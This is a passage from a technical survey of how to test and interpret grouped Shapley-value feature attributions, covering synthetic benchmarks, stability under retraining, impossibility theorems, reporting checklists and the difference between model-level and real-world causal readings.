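Miró-Nicolau and colleagues score groups directly, building on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial bird images. Each bird has six parts, including its beak, wings and tail, which together determine its class. The correct importance of a part is the fall in the model's output when the bird is drawn without it. The training images include birds with missing parts, so these altered images resemble ones the model was trained on.

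An extension of the test covers bird silhouettes and time series. Each series traces the distance from the centre of a silhouette to points around its outline, and each part of the bird corresponds to a segment of the series. The correct answers come from the trained model, so they exist even when it predicts poorly. Tests of nine widely used methods on images, time series and tables found significant limitations.

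For group shares, the difficulty is again the definition of the correct answer, because these are leave-one-out scores rather than Shapley values.

The version for tables departs further from Shapley values. It lowers one feature by 0.01 and records the change in output, which measures the model's local slope. The outcome depends on a weighted sum of sine curves, each of which flattens as its feature approaches the maximum of 1. If the network has learned this rule, a feature at its maximum gets almost no importance, even though its contribution relative to a baseline of 0 is largest there.

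A test of group Shapley values should use exact group Shapley values as its known answers. The test formula should include at least one interaction between groups, because many methods give the same shares when there is none.

### Retraining the model

An artificial problem with known answers tests the method. Retraining tests whether a finding about the real model also holds for other models that predict equally well. The test has four steps.

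1. Fix the groups, the value function, the background rows and the cases to explain.
2. Train at least 20 models with the same procedure, changing the random seed or resampling the training data.
3. Keep the models whose accuracy on held-out data is close to that of the model under audit.
4. Compute the group shares for each model, and report their spread and how often two groups change places.

For a given average gap between two groups' shares, their order reverses more often when the gap varies more across retrained models. If one group's share exceeds another's by 5 percentage points on average, and the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the order will reverse in about 16% of models.

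Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, show several ways to get this test wrong. They trained 50 boosted-tree models on breast cancer data with 30 features, which form 435 pairs, and called a pair unstable if its order changed more than 10% of the time. They found 162 unstable pairs when the test cases changed along with the seed, but 102 when the test cases were fixed.

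The seed also has to affect the training. Without random sampling of rows or columns, all 50 models gave identical rankings, so comparing them did not test stability. Training on different random subsets of the data made 45 pairs unstable even with the seed fixed.

Estimation error can also look like instability. For neural networks on the same data, rerunning KernelSHAP on one fixed model with different background samples made 11% of pairs unstable, compared with 87% when the models differed. An auditor should rerun the method on a fixed model in this way before attributing a change in shares to a change in the model.

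Instability can change the reason given for an individual decision. Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models in a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated income features. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. The most common change was between salary and bonus. A lender could avoid this change by grouping the two as income.

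Shares that stay the same across retrained models can still be wrong. For example, a method that always gave every group an equal share would pass the retraining test perfectly. When shares change between models, they can still be accurate for each one, because the models may differ in which features they use.

### Why no ranking can satisfy three requirements

Caraker and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about the models, no ranking of features can have all of a certain set of properties. A feature's importance here is its overall score in a model, such as its average absolute SHAP value.

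- Faithful: if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

The proof starts with two good models. One gives income more importance than the debt-to-income ratio, and the other does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second. The computer-checked version is written in the proof language Lean.

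The assumption is that such opposing models exist for every pair of features in a correlated group. This is plausible when two features have equal effects and play the same role in the data, because swapping their roles in a good model then gives an equally accurate model with the two importances exchanged. If the training procedure is random and favours neither feature, each feature ranks above the other in half of the models.

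This argument depends on the features being both equally important and correlated. Two independent features with equal effects can also swap ranks after retraining, but usually only because of small differences in their scores. When the features are near copies, their scores can change greatly, as they did in the earlier models with similar predictions.

Correlated features with clearly different importance can keep their order. In LendingClub loan data, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but were not an unstable pair. It isn't clear how large the difference in importance has to be. For two features with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differed by 0.2, the order reversed 48% of the time in one of the paper's simulations and never in another.

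The theorem also allows an accurate explanation of a single model. A ranking for the lender's current model can be faithful and complete, but it can't also be faithful to every model the lender might have trained instead.

### The survey of 77 data sets

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public data sets and checked every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They counted a data set as unstable if, for at least one pair, the less common order of the two features appeared in more than 10% of the models. They found that 52 data sets, or 68%, were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 77%.

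| Number of features | Data sets | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 (93%) |

Part of this increase comes from the counting rule, because one unstable pair is enough for a data set to be counted, and data sets with more features usually have more pairs. The 68% therefore doesn't mean that most rankings or most pairs are unstable, and it doesn't measure how far the shares moved.

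Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because, with 20 models, the survey often misses unstable pairs close to the 10% threshold. But by their calculation, it also has a 7.5% chance of wrongly counting a pair as unstable when the pair's less common order has a true frequency of 5%. With 30 such pairs, it would wrongly count at least one about 90% of the time if the pairs were independent.

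The result held up under other training settings. On eight of the data sets, between 50% and 75% were unstable under three configurations. This is good evidence that analysts should check for instability, but weak evidence of how often a particular share will change.

### Averaging over models

The proposed remedy, DASH, trains several models separately and averages each feature's importance over them. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, features in the same correlated set changed order 18.7% of the time with single models and 3.7% with averages over 25 models. Resampling the data used to explain a single model didn't help, because the instability came from differences between models.

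If two features' importances differ by Δ on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of σ across models, the number of models needed for a 5% chance of the wrong order is

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

When Δ/σ is 0.5, this gives 11 models. For the perimeter and area of the largest cells in the breast cancer data, Δ/σ was about 0.15, which gives about 120 models.

Caraker and colleagues nevertheless report that the order of these two features stopped changing when they averaged over 50 models. That is probably an artefact, because the experiment had only 50 models, so every average over 50 used the same ones. Their formula predicts that separate sets of 50 would still give the wrong order about 14% of the time.

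Averaging does not produce a complete ranking, because equally important features should tie. Their averages will rarely be exactly equal in practice, so the analyst has to decide when a gap is too small to count. The paper uses 1.96 standard errors as the cut-off.

The average also no longer describes the model in use. If that model relies entirely on income while similar models rely on the debt-to-income ratio, the average may give the two features equal importance. An audit should report the deployed model's own shares first, along with the spread across retrained models. The average is more useful to a researcher asking which features this kind of model tends to use.

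### Whether group totals are steadier

The mathematics of linear regression suggests that a correlated group's total should change less than the division within it. Take two standardized features with correlation ρ and estimate their coefficients, β1 and β2, from n cases with noise variance σ². Then

Var(β1 − β2) = 2σ² / [n(1 − ρ)]

Var(β1 + β2) = 2σ² / [n(1 + ρ)]

When two features have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference between their coefficients is 19 times that of the sum, so its standard deviation is about 4.4 times as large. When both features equal 1 and their averages are 0, the group's marginal contribution is the sum of the coefficients. Retraining can therefore move credit between the features while barely changing the group's total.

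Caraker and colleagues recommend telling readers that "the group's total importance is stable", but they don't measure how much group totals vary. They also note that a group's share of a prediction can differ between models. The experiments of Miroshnikov and colleagues support the claim more directly, since their group explanations stayed close to the true function's while the single-feature explanations did not.

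The order of summing and taking absolute values also matters. DASH takes absolute values for single features, so adding its scores can give an unstable group total even when the group's real contribution is constant. Suppose x1 and x2 are near copies that form one group, x3 is independent, all three equal 1, and their averages are 0. The three models below then make nearly the same predictions.

| Model | Contributions of x1 and x2 | Group share from signed total | Group share from absolute values |
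|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 + 2x3 | 1, 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2x1 + 2x3 | 2, 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3x1 − x2 + 2x3 | 3, −1 | 50% | 67% |

The analyst should compute the group's contribution before taking its absolute value. Putting x1 and x2 in different groups would make the group shares as unstable as the single-feature shares. Even with well-chosen groups, the analyst should measure the totals directly in the retraining test, because the variance formulas apply only to linear regression.

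### Agreement between methods

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether agreement between attribution methods confirms their answers, using GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Their units were 32,768 internal features of the model, rather than input features or groups of them. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once.

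Researchers trained two classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from GPT-2's internal features, and used SHAP and two gradient-based methods to explain the classifiers. They then changed 116 internal features one at a time and measured how each change affected GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

For the non-linear classifier, the rank correlations between the three methods' scores were 0.42 to 0.80. The scores' correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were −0.16 to −0.03, and none of these was statistically significant.

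For the linear classifier, all three methods reduce to the same formula, so their perfect agreement added no evidence about GPT-2. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with their direction.

The SHAP attributions explained the classifiers' outputs, while the interventions measured GPT-2's output, so the study doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed the classifiers. For the linear classifier, the SHAP values were exact. A correct explanation of one model was therefore a poor guide to another model that used the same features. The study also covers only one small language model, one layer and one task, so its correlations may not be typical of group shares.

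Methods that agree can still be wrong, because methods that share an assumption can share its errors. For example, two programs that use the same unsuitable baseline can return the same misleading shares. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that a method is wrong, because marginal and conditional shares can differ even when both are correct.

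## Reading a share as a cause of the model's output

Marginal shares, unlike conditional shares, describe what happens when someone changes the model's inputs. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gave the standard argument for this, in four steps.

1. Separate each real feature from the matching input. An applicant's income is a fact about the applicant, while the income input is a number that the lender's computer passes to the model. The two normally match, but someone could enter a different number.
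2. The model computes its output from the inputs alone, so anything else about the applicant can affect the score only by changing an input.
3. An intervention sets some of the inputs to chosen values. This cuts those inputs off from the real features, and it leaves the other inputs with their usual joint distribution.
4. The average output under the intervention is therefore the average of f with the chosen inputs fixed and the others drawn from the data as a whole.

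In Judea Pearl's notation, where do(X_S = x_S) means setting the inputs in S from outside, the result is

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. In the earlier model f = x1, where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8, the output averages 1.6 over cases observed to have x2 = 2. Setting the x2 input to 2 in every case leaves the average output at 0, because the model's output does not depend on that input.

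This argument needs no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the inputs determine the output. So it holds however the real features affect one another, but it supports only claims about the model's computation. A marginal share for income describes the effect of entering a different number in the income field. If the applicant actually earned more, their savings and debts might also change, which would change several other inputs.

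Do-notation is now common in definitions of the marginal value function, as in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026). But *Null importance* (2026) uses the same expression to define causal Shapley values, a name other researchers give to methods that need a causal graph of the real features. Readers should therefore check whether the interventions in a report apply to the model's inputs or to real variables.

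Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, in which marginal values matched the correct contributions much more closely than conditional values did. The experiments add little to the argument, because they defined the correct contribution by the same formula that gives the marginal value.

### Replies in favour of conditional values

Chen and colleagues argue for conditional values on the grounds that some users want to learn about the data. Their reason limits the scope of the causal argument but does not contradict it.

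Rozenfeld objects that conditional values assume causal links that may not exist. Take f = x1 again, with both features equal to 2, and suppose the calculation always adds causes before their effects. If x1 causes x2, x1 gets 2 points and x2 gets 0. If x2 causes x1, x1 gets 0.4 and x2 gets 1.6. The averages, 1.2 for x1 and 0.8 for x2, are the conditional Shapley values, so Rozenfeld concludes that these values mix two opposite causal assumptions. However, any Shapley value for two features is an average over the two orders of adding them, so this arithmetic alone doesn't show that conditional values assume causation. The objection applies when someone reads the values as causal effects.

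The main objection to marginal values is that the imposed inputs may be impossible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model whose third feature is computed as x3 = x1·x2. If x1 and x2 both equal 2, x3 must be 4. But when x3 is absent, the marginal calculation takes its value from other cases, so the model may receive the inputs 2, 2 and −1.

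Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate illegally on realistic cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates. KernelSHAP's explanations made these models look fair.

Rozenfeld answers that impossible inputs are a practical problem, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, and don't undermine the theory. Rozenfeld is right about the causal claim, because a computer can run the model on 2, 2 and −1, and the result is a fact about the model. But Slack's models show that such facts can be irrelevant to how a model treats real people, so an auditor can't dismiss the problem as merely practical.

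Grouping removes some of these inputs. If x1, x2 and x3 form one group, they all come either from the case being explained or from the same background row, so x3 always equals x1·x2. The analyst can also treat the step that computes x3 as part of the model, which leaves x1 and x2 as the only inputs. Neither remedy helps when values from separate groups can form an impossible pair, such as an age under 16 and a driving licence. The analyst can then repeat the calculation with a background sample that doesn't create such pairs and see how much the shares change.

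### Average effects and single changes

Even when every input is realistic, a contribution doesn't predict the effect of a particular change. In the loan example, group A's contribution of 6 points is the average of the 3 points it adds to the baseline and the 9 points lost by removing it from the full record. Removing only a1 lowers this applicant's score by 8, and removing only a2 lowers it by 7, so no change to A alone lowers the score by 6.

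A contribution of zero can be just as misleading. Suppose a score is 3a + 5b − 6ab, with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros. Adding a first raises the score by 3, and adding it after b lowers the score by 3, so its average contribution is 0. Yet removing a from the full record raises the score from 2 to 5.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in *Nature* of the eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which researchers made this mistake. They took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

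Kumar and colleagues give two more examples of contributions that mislead people who want to change an outcome. In the first, a model has one feature and outputs 2 − (x − 1)². The feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature's contribution is also 2. This output is the maximum, and any change in x would lower it, but the person might take the positive contribution as a reason to raise x.

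The second model multiplies independent features that each average zero. If any feature is absent, the average output is zero, so every feature gets an equal contribution, whatever its value. The table shows this for features equal to 1, 2 and 10, whose product is 20.

| Feature value | Contribution | Change if the feature is set to its average | Change if the feature rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
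| 1 | 6.67 | −20 | +20 |
| 2 | 6.67 | −20 | +10 |
| 10 | 6.67 | −20 | +2 |

The contributions don't match either kind of change. Kumar and colleagues connect this mismatch to the linearity property of Shapley values. The property suits models that are sums of separate terms, where each contribution depends on only one term. Kumar and colleagues see much less reason to require it when features interact.

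Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance. Their examples support the narrower conclusion that Shapley values correctly answer the question that defines them but are poor guides to action. This matters because users often misunderstand that question. The paper cites a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

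### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether one can tell from contributions how a model responds to small changes in a particular case's features. For example, an applicant might want to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise the score. Each of the following three models has one feature, with a value of 2 and a baseline of 0.

| Model | Contribution | Output at 1.5 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.5 |
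|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3x up to x = 1, then 4 − x | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The contribution is 2 in every row, because it depends only on the outputs at 0 and 2. Raising the feature raises the output in one model, lowers it in another and has no effect in the last.

The main theorem generalizes this example. It has four conditions.

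- The contributions add up to the prediction minus the average output under the baseline.
- If the model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature's contribution depends only on its own term.
- The feature can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes some values outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
- The possible models include ones that combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it.

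Marginal SHAP values and integrated gradients satisfy the first two conditions, with a minor technical requirement for integrated gradients. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the last one. Suppose a user then tries to distinguish two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, with a rule that uses only the contributions. The theorem states that

guaranteed sensitivity + guaranteed specificity ≤ 1

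Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability of reporting that it is absent when the model doesn't have it. "Guaranteed" means the lowest value over all possible models. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, so no rule based on the contributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof constructs a pair of models like those in the table. One model's output rises near the case and the other's falls, but their slopes further away are chosen so that both models give the same contributions. No rule based on those contributions can therefore tell the models apart.

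Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to sets of features, so knowing every contribution within a group doesn't help either. Their constructed models are sums of one-feature terms. For such models, a group's marginal Shapley value equals the sum of its features' values, so the same models are counterexamples for group shares. The proof doesn't cover conditional values, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result. It also doesn't apply to yes-or-no features like those in the loan score, where the difficulty comes from averaging over coalitions.

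The models in the table have at most two straight pieces, although You et al. describe the theorem as a result about highly complex models. The theorem's limitation is that it concerns the worst case, so it rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that contributions are useless for every model. A user who knows that the model is linear, for example, can recover the slope by dividing the contribution by the feature's distance from its average.

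Contributions can also mislead on average in very simple models. For the model ax² − x at x = 1, with a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.6, the contribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time if a follows a standard normal distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the error rate is between 25% and 50% for a wider family of such models.

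They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted this about as well as random guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method did poorly on images.

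Part of this poor performance may come from the decision rule. To predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, the rule compared the contribution with a fixed threshold and ignored whether the feature was above or below its average. That fails even for a linear model. If the coefficient is 2, the average is 5 and the feature equals 4, the contribution is −2, but raising the feature still raises the output. The experiments are good evidence against using the sign of a contribution to predict how the output would change, but weaker evidence about what a careful analyst could learn from the contribution.

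### Testing the change directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead of inferring its response from contributions. For example, one run with a specific higher income in the income field gives the score at that income.

Checking a whole range of changes takes more runs, especially when several features can change together. Suppose the model's output can't change faster than its inputs, and the user wants to know whether changes of up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. For one feature, their formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.6ⁿ of detecting such an effect in n random runs, so five runs are enough for a 90% chance. For ten features that change together, they estimate about 20,000 runs.

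Feature contributions can predict how the model's output would change if a feature changed, provided the model is close to additive near the case. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and the SHAP values for age are higher among older patients. In one of the paper's examples, the predicted risk falls as this patient's age rises, because changing the age also changes the contributions of other features. The doctor could therefore be wrong to infer from the SHAP values that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older.

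They measure this problem by how much a feature's contribution varies among similar cases with the same value of that feature. If this variance is at most ε on average for each of d features, an additive model can match the original in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. The same algebra works for groups, so with five groups and ε = 0.0004, the mean squared error is at most 0.01 and the typical error is at most 0.1.

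The proposed "explanation card" also changes the feature in each of the 50 most similar cases and plots the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction. If the gap between these is wide, the card includes a warning to the doctor not to infer the effect of a change from the SHAP values. To audit groups of features, the analyst can do the same by replacing a whole group's values with those of other realistic cases.

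### What each sentence would need

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of causal statement that published applied papers make without adequate support. The table gives a version of each for the loan example, where the applicant scores 12 and the baseline scores 0.

| Common sentence | What would have to be true | Wording the loan example supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Income caused the score." | The score would have been different with baseline income inputs and the other inputs unchanged. | "Compared with the baseline, income accounts for 6 of the 12 points, averaged over both orders of adding the groups." |
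| "Changing income would move the score by 6 points." | The change is to the baseline values, and the model has no interactions between income and the other groups. | "Replacing the income inputs with baseline values, with repayment unchanged, lowers the score from 12 to 3." |
| "Income matters as much as repayment history in reality." | A causal model of the real outcome, supported by evidence, gives them equal effects. | "Income and repayment history contribute equally to this applicant's score in this model." |

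The loan example meets the condition for "Income caused the score", since the score falls from 12 to 3. But repayment history meets it too, so it would be wrong to call income *the* cause. The earlier case, in which either of two factors can trigger a penalty, shows that a positive contribution isn't enough to establish even the weaker claim that a feature was a cause.

Predicting the size of a change requires a stricter condition. If the loan score had no interaction term, income would contribute 3 points and removing it would lower the score by exactly 3. With a marginal value function and no interactions between groups, a group's contribution is the average fall in the score from replacing the group's inputs with values from random background cases. The contribution still doesn't give the effect of a one-unit increase in an input.

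The claim about reality needs evidence from outside the model.

### A reporting checklist for groups

Readers can judge these claims only if they know how the analyst produced the shares. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist, which they offer as a proposal and not an agreed standard. The table adapts it to groups of features and fills it in for the loan example.

| Item | What to report for groups | Loan example |
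|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The model, the output scale and whether the shares explain one case or an average | The score for one applicant |
| 2. Features and display | The members of each group and any conversion to percentages | A = {a1, a2}, B = {b}; shares of the signed total |
| 3. Baseline | The reference input or background sample | All zeros, with a score of 0 |
| 4. Value function | How the analyst fills in absent groups | Single-baseline |
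| 5. Coalitions | Whether groups or features are the players, and which coalitions the analyst evaluates | Groups; all four coalitions |
| 6. Properties | Which mathematical properties hold and which don't | The four Shapley properties hold for groups; shares can change if A is split |
| 7. Approximation | Sample sizes, random seeds and uncertainty | None; the calculation is exact |
| 8. Sanity checks | Whether contributions change when the model or training labels are randomized | Doubling b's coefficient changes the contributions from 6 and 6 to 6 and 9 |
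| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one test of each, using whole groups | Single removals lower the score by 9 and 9; setting a2 to 0 changes the contributions to 2 and 3 |
| 10. Known failure modes | Problems likely in this setting | Half of the score comes from an interaction between groups |

The randomization checks in item 8 test whether an attribution depends on what the model learned. The analyst replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones, or retrains it on shuffled outcomes, and expects the attribution to change. For groups, the analyst should compare contributions in points as well as shares. For example, deleting the interaction from the loan score reduces both groups' contributions from 6 points to 3 but leaves both shares at 50%.

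Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit model that has 14 features. They use TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference cases and report no sampling error, which is correct only if those 1,000 cases are themselves the baseline. Under item 10, they warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which would be a reason to report them as one group.

The checklist mentions the mistake of reading a share as a cause only in item 10, among the failure modes. An auditor can make the limits of the shares clearer by also reporting the model's output when each group is removed on its own.

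## Reading a share as a cause of the real outcome

Suppose laboratory results get most of the credit for the risk that a hospital's model predicts for a patient. A doctor may then try to improve those results, expecting the patient to become healthier. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables…"*, distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the real world, which this doctor has confused. Hidden factors can affect the patient's health even though they cannot distort the effect of an input on the model's output.

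### A diabetes model

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Their simulated glucose readings follow the rule

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes equals 1 for 15% of people and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrates at breakfast average 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. All three are independent, so the amount eaten at breakfast is unrelated to whether a person has diabetes.

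The best linear predictor of diabetes first subtracts the effect of breakfast from the reading:

glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates = 85 + 40 × diabetes + noise

The variance of diabetes is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. The slope for predicting diabetes from the corrected reading is their covariance divided by the variance of the corrected reading:

(40 × 0.1275) / (40² × 0.1275 + 10²) = 5.1/304 ≈ 0.0168

The predictor therefore adds 0.0168 per unit of glucose and subtracts 0.4 × 0.0168 = 0.0067 per gram of carbohydrate. It gives carbohydrates no further weight, because they are unrelated to both diabetes and the corrected reading.

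Now take a patient who ate 110 grams and has a glucose reading of 155. The average reading is 115. With glucose as the "laboratory" group and carbohydrates as the "diet" group, the marginal contributions are

laboratory = 0.0168 × (155 − 115) ≈ +0.67

diet = −0.0067 × (110 − 60) ≈ −0.34

The predicted risk is about 0.49, which is 0.34 above the average of 0.15. The shares are 200% for laboratory and −100% for diet. Someone who reads these shares as causes would conclude that glucose caused the disease and that a large breakfast protected against it. The table shows that both conclusions are wrong.

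| Change | Predicted risk | Effect on diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | – |
| Enter 60 grams in the computer and leave glucose at 155 | 0.82 | None |
| Eat 60 grams, so that glucose is 135 | 0.49 | None |
| Eat 110 grams and take a drug that lowers glucose to 135 | 0.15 | None |

Changing only the carbohydrate input moves the prediction by the full 0.34, but eating a smaller breakfast doesn't move it, because the glucose reading falls too and the two effects cancel.

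### Colliders, suppressors and confounders

In a causal graph of this example, arrows run from carbohydrates and diabetes to glucose, so glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes. The two causes are independent in the population as a whole, but holding the collider fixed, by looking only at people with the same reading, creates an association between them. If two patients both have a reading of 155, the one who ate 110 grams is less likely to have diabetes, because breakfast explains part of the high reading.

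Carbohydrates are a suppressor variable because they help the model only by removing irrelevant variation from glucose. A linear model explains about 50% of the variance in diabetes with glucose alone and 67% with both features.

If carbohydrates also caused diabetes, they would be a confounder, and glucose and diabetes would be associated partly because carbohydrates affect both. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that attribution methods don't distinguish confounders from suppressors. Both can get credit, and telling them apart requires the causal graph.

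Conditional values don't solve the problem. If we estimate the conditional averages with linear regressions, adding diet first doesn't change the prediction, while adding it after glucose lowers the prediction from 0.65 to 0.49. These changes average about −0.08, so diet still looks protective, with a share of −25%.

### Five conditions for a causal reading

An analyst can read a group's contribution as an effect on the real outcome only if the model, the group and the other features meet several conditions.

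The model has to estimate the outcome well at every input the calculation uses, including rare combinations of feature values. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in the SHAP software's documentation, shows how this can fail. In its simulation of 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, advertising had no effect on renewal, but the company's advertising spending on each customer closely followed how much the customer used the product and how recent the last upgrade was. Fitting the boosted-tree model favored simple solutions, so the model used advertising as a stand-in for those two real causes.

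Such a model can predict well for existing customers. However, the marginal calculation also uses the model's predictions for heavy advertising to people who rarely use the product, and those predictions are wrong. Dillon and colleagues then adjusted for usage and upgrades by removing the predictable part of both advertising and renewal and comparing what was left. They found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

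Disagreement between models is a warning against reading a share as a cause. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, trained three kinds of model to predict the fuel economy of 398 cars. The models disagreed about whether slower acceleration was associated with better or worse fuel economy when the other features were held fixed.

There must also be no unmeasured confounder linking the group to the outcome. In the subscription example, customers who needed the product more were likelier to renew and also likelier to report bugs, but the company had no measure of need. The model therefore treated bug reports as a sign of renewal, even though in the simulation reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one made it less likely. Discounts went mostly to customers with less need, so they appeared to discourage renewal, although their true effect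 was small and positive.

Dillon and colleagues found that discounts, advertising and bug reports were the three most important features in the model. A manager who treated that ranking as a list of things to change would have been wrong about all three. The model did capture the effect of the regional economy, which was independent of the other features and of anything unmeasured. But Khademi and Honavar note in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) that an analyst can't test for unmeasured confounders with observational data alone, and so has to rule them out with knowledge of the subject.

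The group also must not include effects of the outcome. The laboratory group fails this condition because diabetes raises glucose. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied. The estimate may be good, but adding a few points to a grade won't change how long the student studied.

A fourth condition is that the other features in the model must not be colliders or steps on the causal path that the analyst wants to measure. Colliders can make a real cause look protective. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and on its own it is associated with higher risk. But when the model also uses glucose and average blood sugar, which are colliders between BMI and diabetes, high BMI gets mostly negative Shapley values.

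Intermediate steps between a feature and the outcome cause a different error, because holding them fixed removes part of the feature's effect. Zhao and Hastie studied house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Prices were higher further from the city's employment centres, but when they held the other features fixed, the model predicted higher prices closer in. They attribute this to distance also affecting things like crime, which lower prices near the centre. The direct effect of distance can therefore be the opposite of its total effect. According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), marginal Shapley values can represent only direct effects.

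Finally, the intervention on the group has to be well defined, and the data have to include cases like it. One requirement Khademi and Honavar list is that everyone who gets a treatment gets the same version of it. "Lower BMI" doesn't meet this requirement, because exercise, surgery and illness all lower BMI but affect health differently. The requirement is harder to meet for a group, because the analyst has to specify what happens to every feature in it.

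Zhao and Hastie describe a model of pneumonia deaths whose data lacked the relevant cases. The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital's policy was to send them straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. The data therefore contained little information about asthma patients who receive ordinary care, whose risk may be much higher. If the hospital used the model to decide who could go home, some asthma patients would no longer get intensive care.

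### Why one table can't answer every causal question

Even when one group meets the conditions, the others in the same table may not. Suppose education raises income, and both raise savings:

income = education + noise

savings = education + 2 × income

Education, income and savings are all measured relative to an average of 0. If a person's education and income both equal 1, education contributes 1 to the prediction and income contributes 2, or 33% and 67%. The 2 for income is also its correct causal effect, because the model includes education, which is a confounder of income and savings. One more unit of income adds 2 units of savings, whatever caused the increase.

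The figure for education leaves out most of its effect. One more unit of education adds 1 unit of savings directly and another 2 through income, for a total of 3. Education therefore has a larger total effect than income but a smaller share. Removing income from the model would give the correct total for education but leave no figure for income.

Epidemiologists call this mistake the Table 2 fallacy, a name Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularized in 2013. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single model adjusts every variable for all the others, even though a variable may confound the effect of one and lie on the causal path from another to the outcome. *Reflection on modern methods* gives the example of a model built to estimate how starting chemotherapy affects the risk of blood clots. The coefficient for chemotherapy can represent a total effect,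 but the other coefficients generally can't. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* advises against interpreting the coefficients of confounders at all.

The same objection applies when readers compare groups in a table of shares. Estimating the total effects of five groups will usually require five analyses, each with its own set of adjustments.

### Which methods credit suppressors

Wilming and colleagues worked out exactly what popular methods do with a suppressor. In their example, as in the earlier model x1 − x2, only x1 carries the signal, which is now one of two classes, and x2 is pure noise. If the noise in the two features has a correlation of c and standard deviations of s1 and s2, the best classifier gives x2 a weight of −c·s1/s2 for every unit of weight on x1.

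With c = 0.8, s1² = 0.8 and s2² = 0.5, that ratio is −1.01. The feature that carries no information about the class therefore gets slightly more weight, in absolute value, than the informative feature. Looking only at the top-ranked features does not exclude uninformative ones.

| Methods that credit the suppressor | Methods that give it zero |
|---|---|
| Model weights, gradients, integrated gradients and LIME | Covariance between the feature and the output |
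| Marginal and conditional Shapley values | Average output among cases with each value of the feature |
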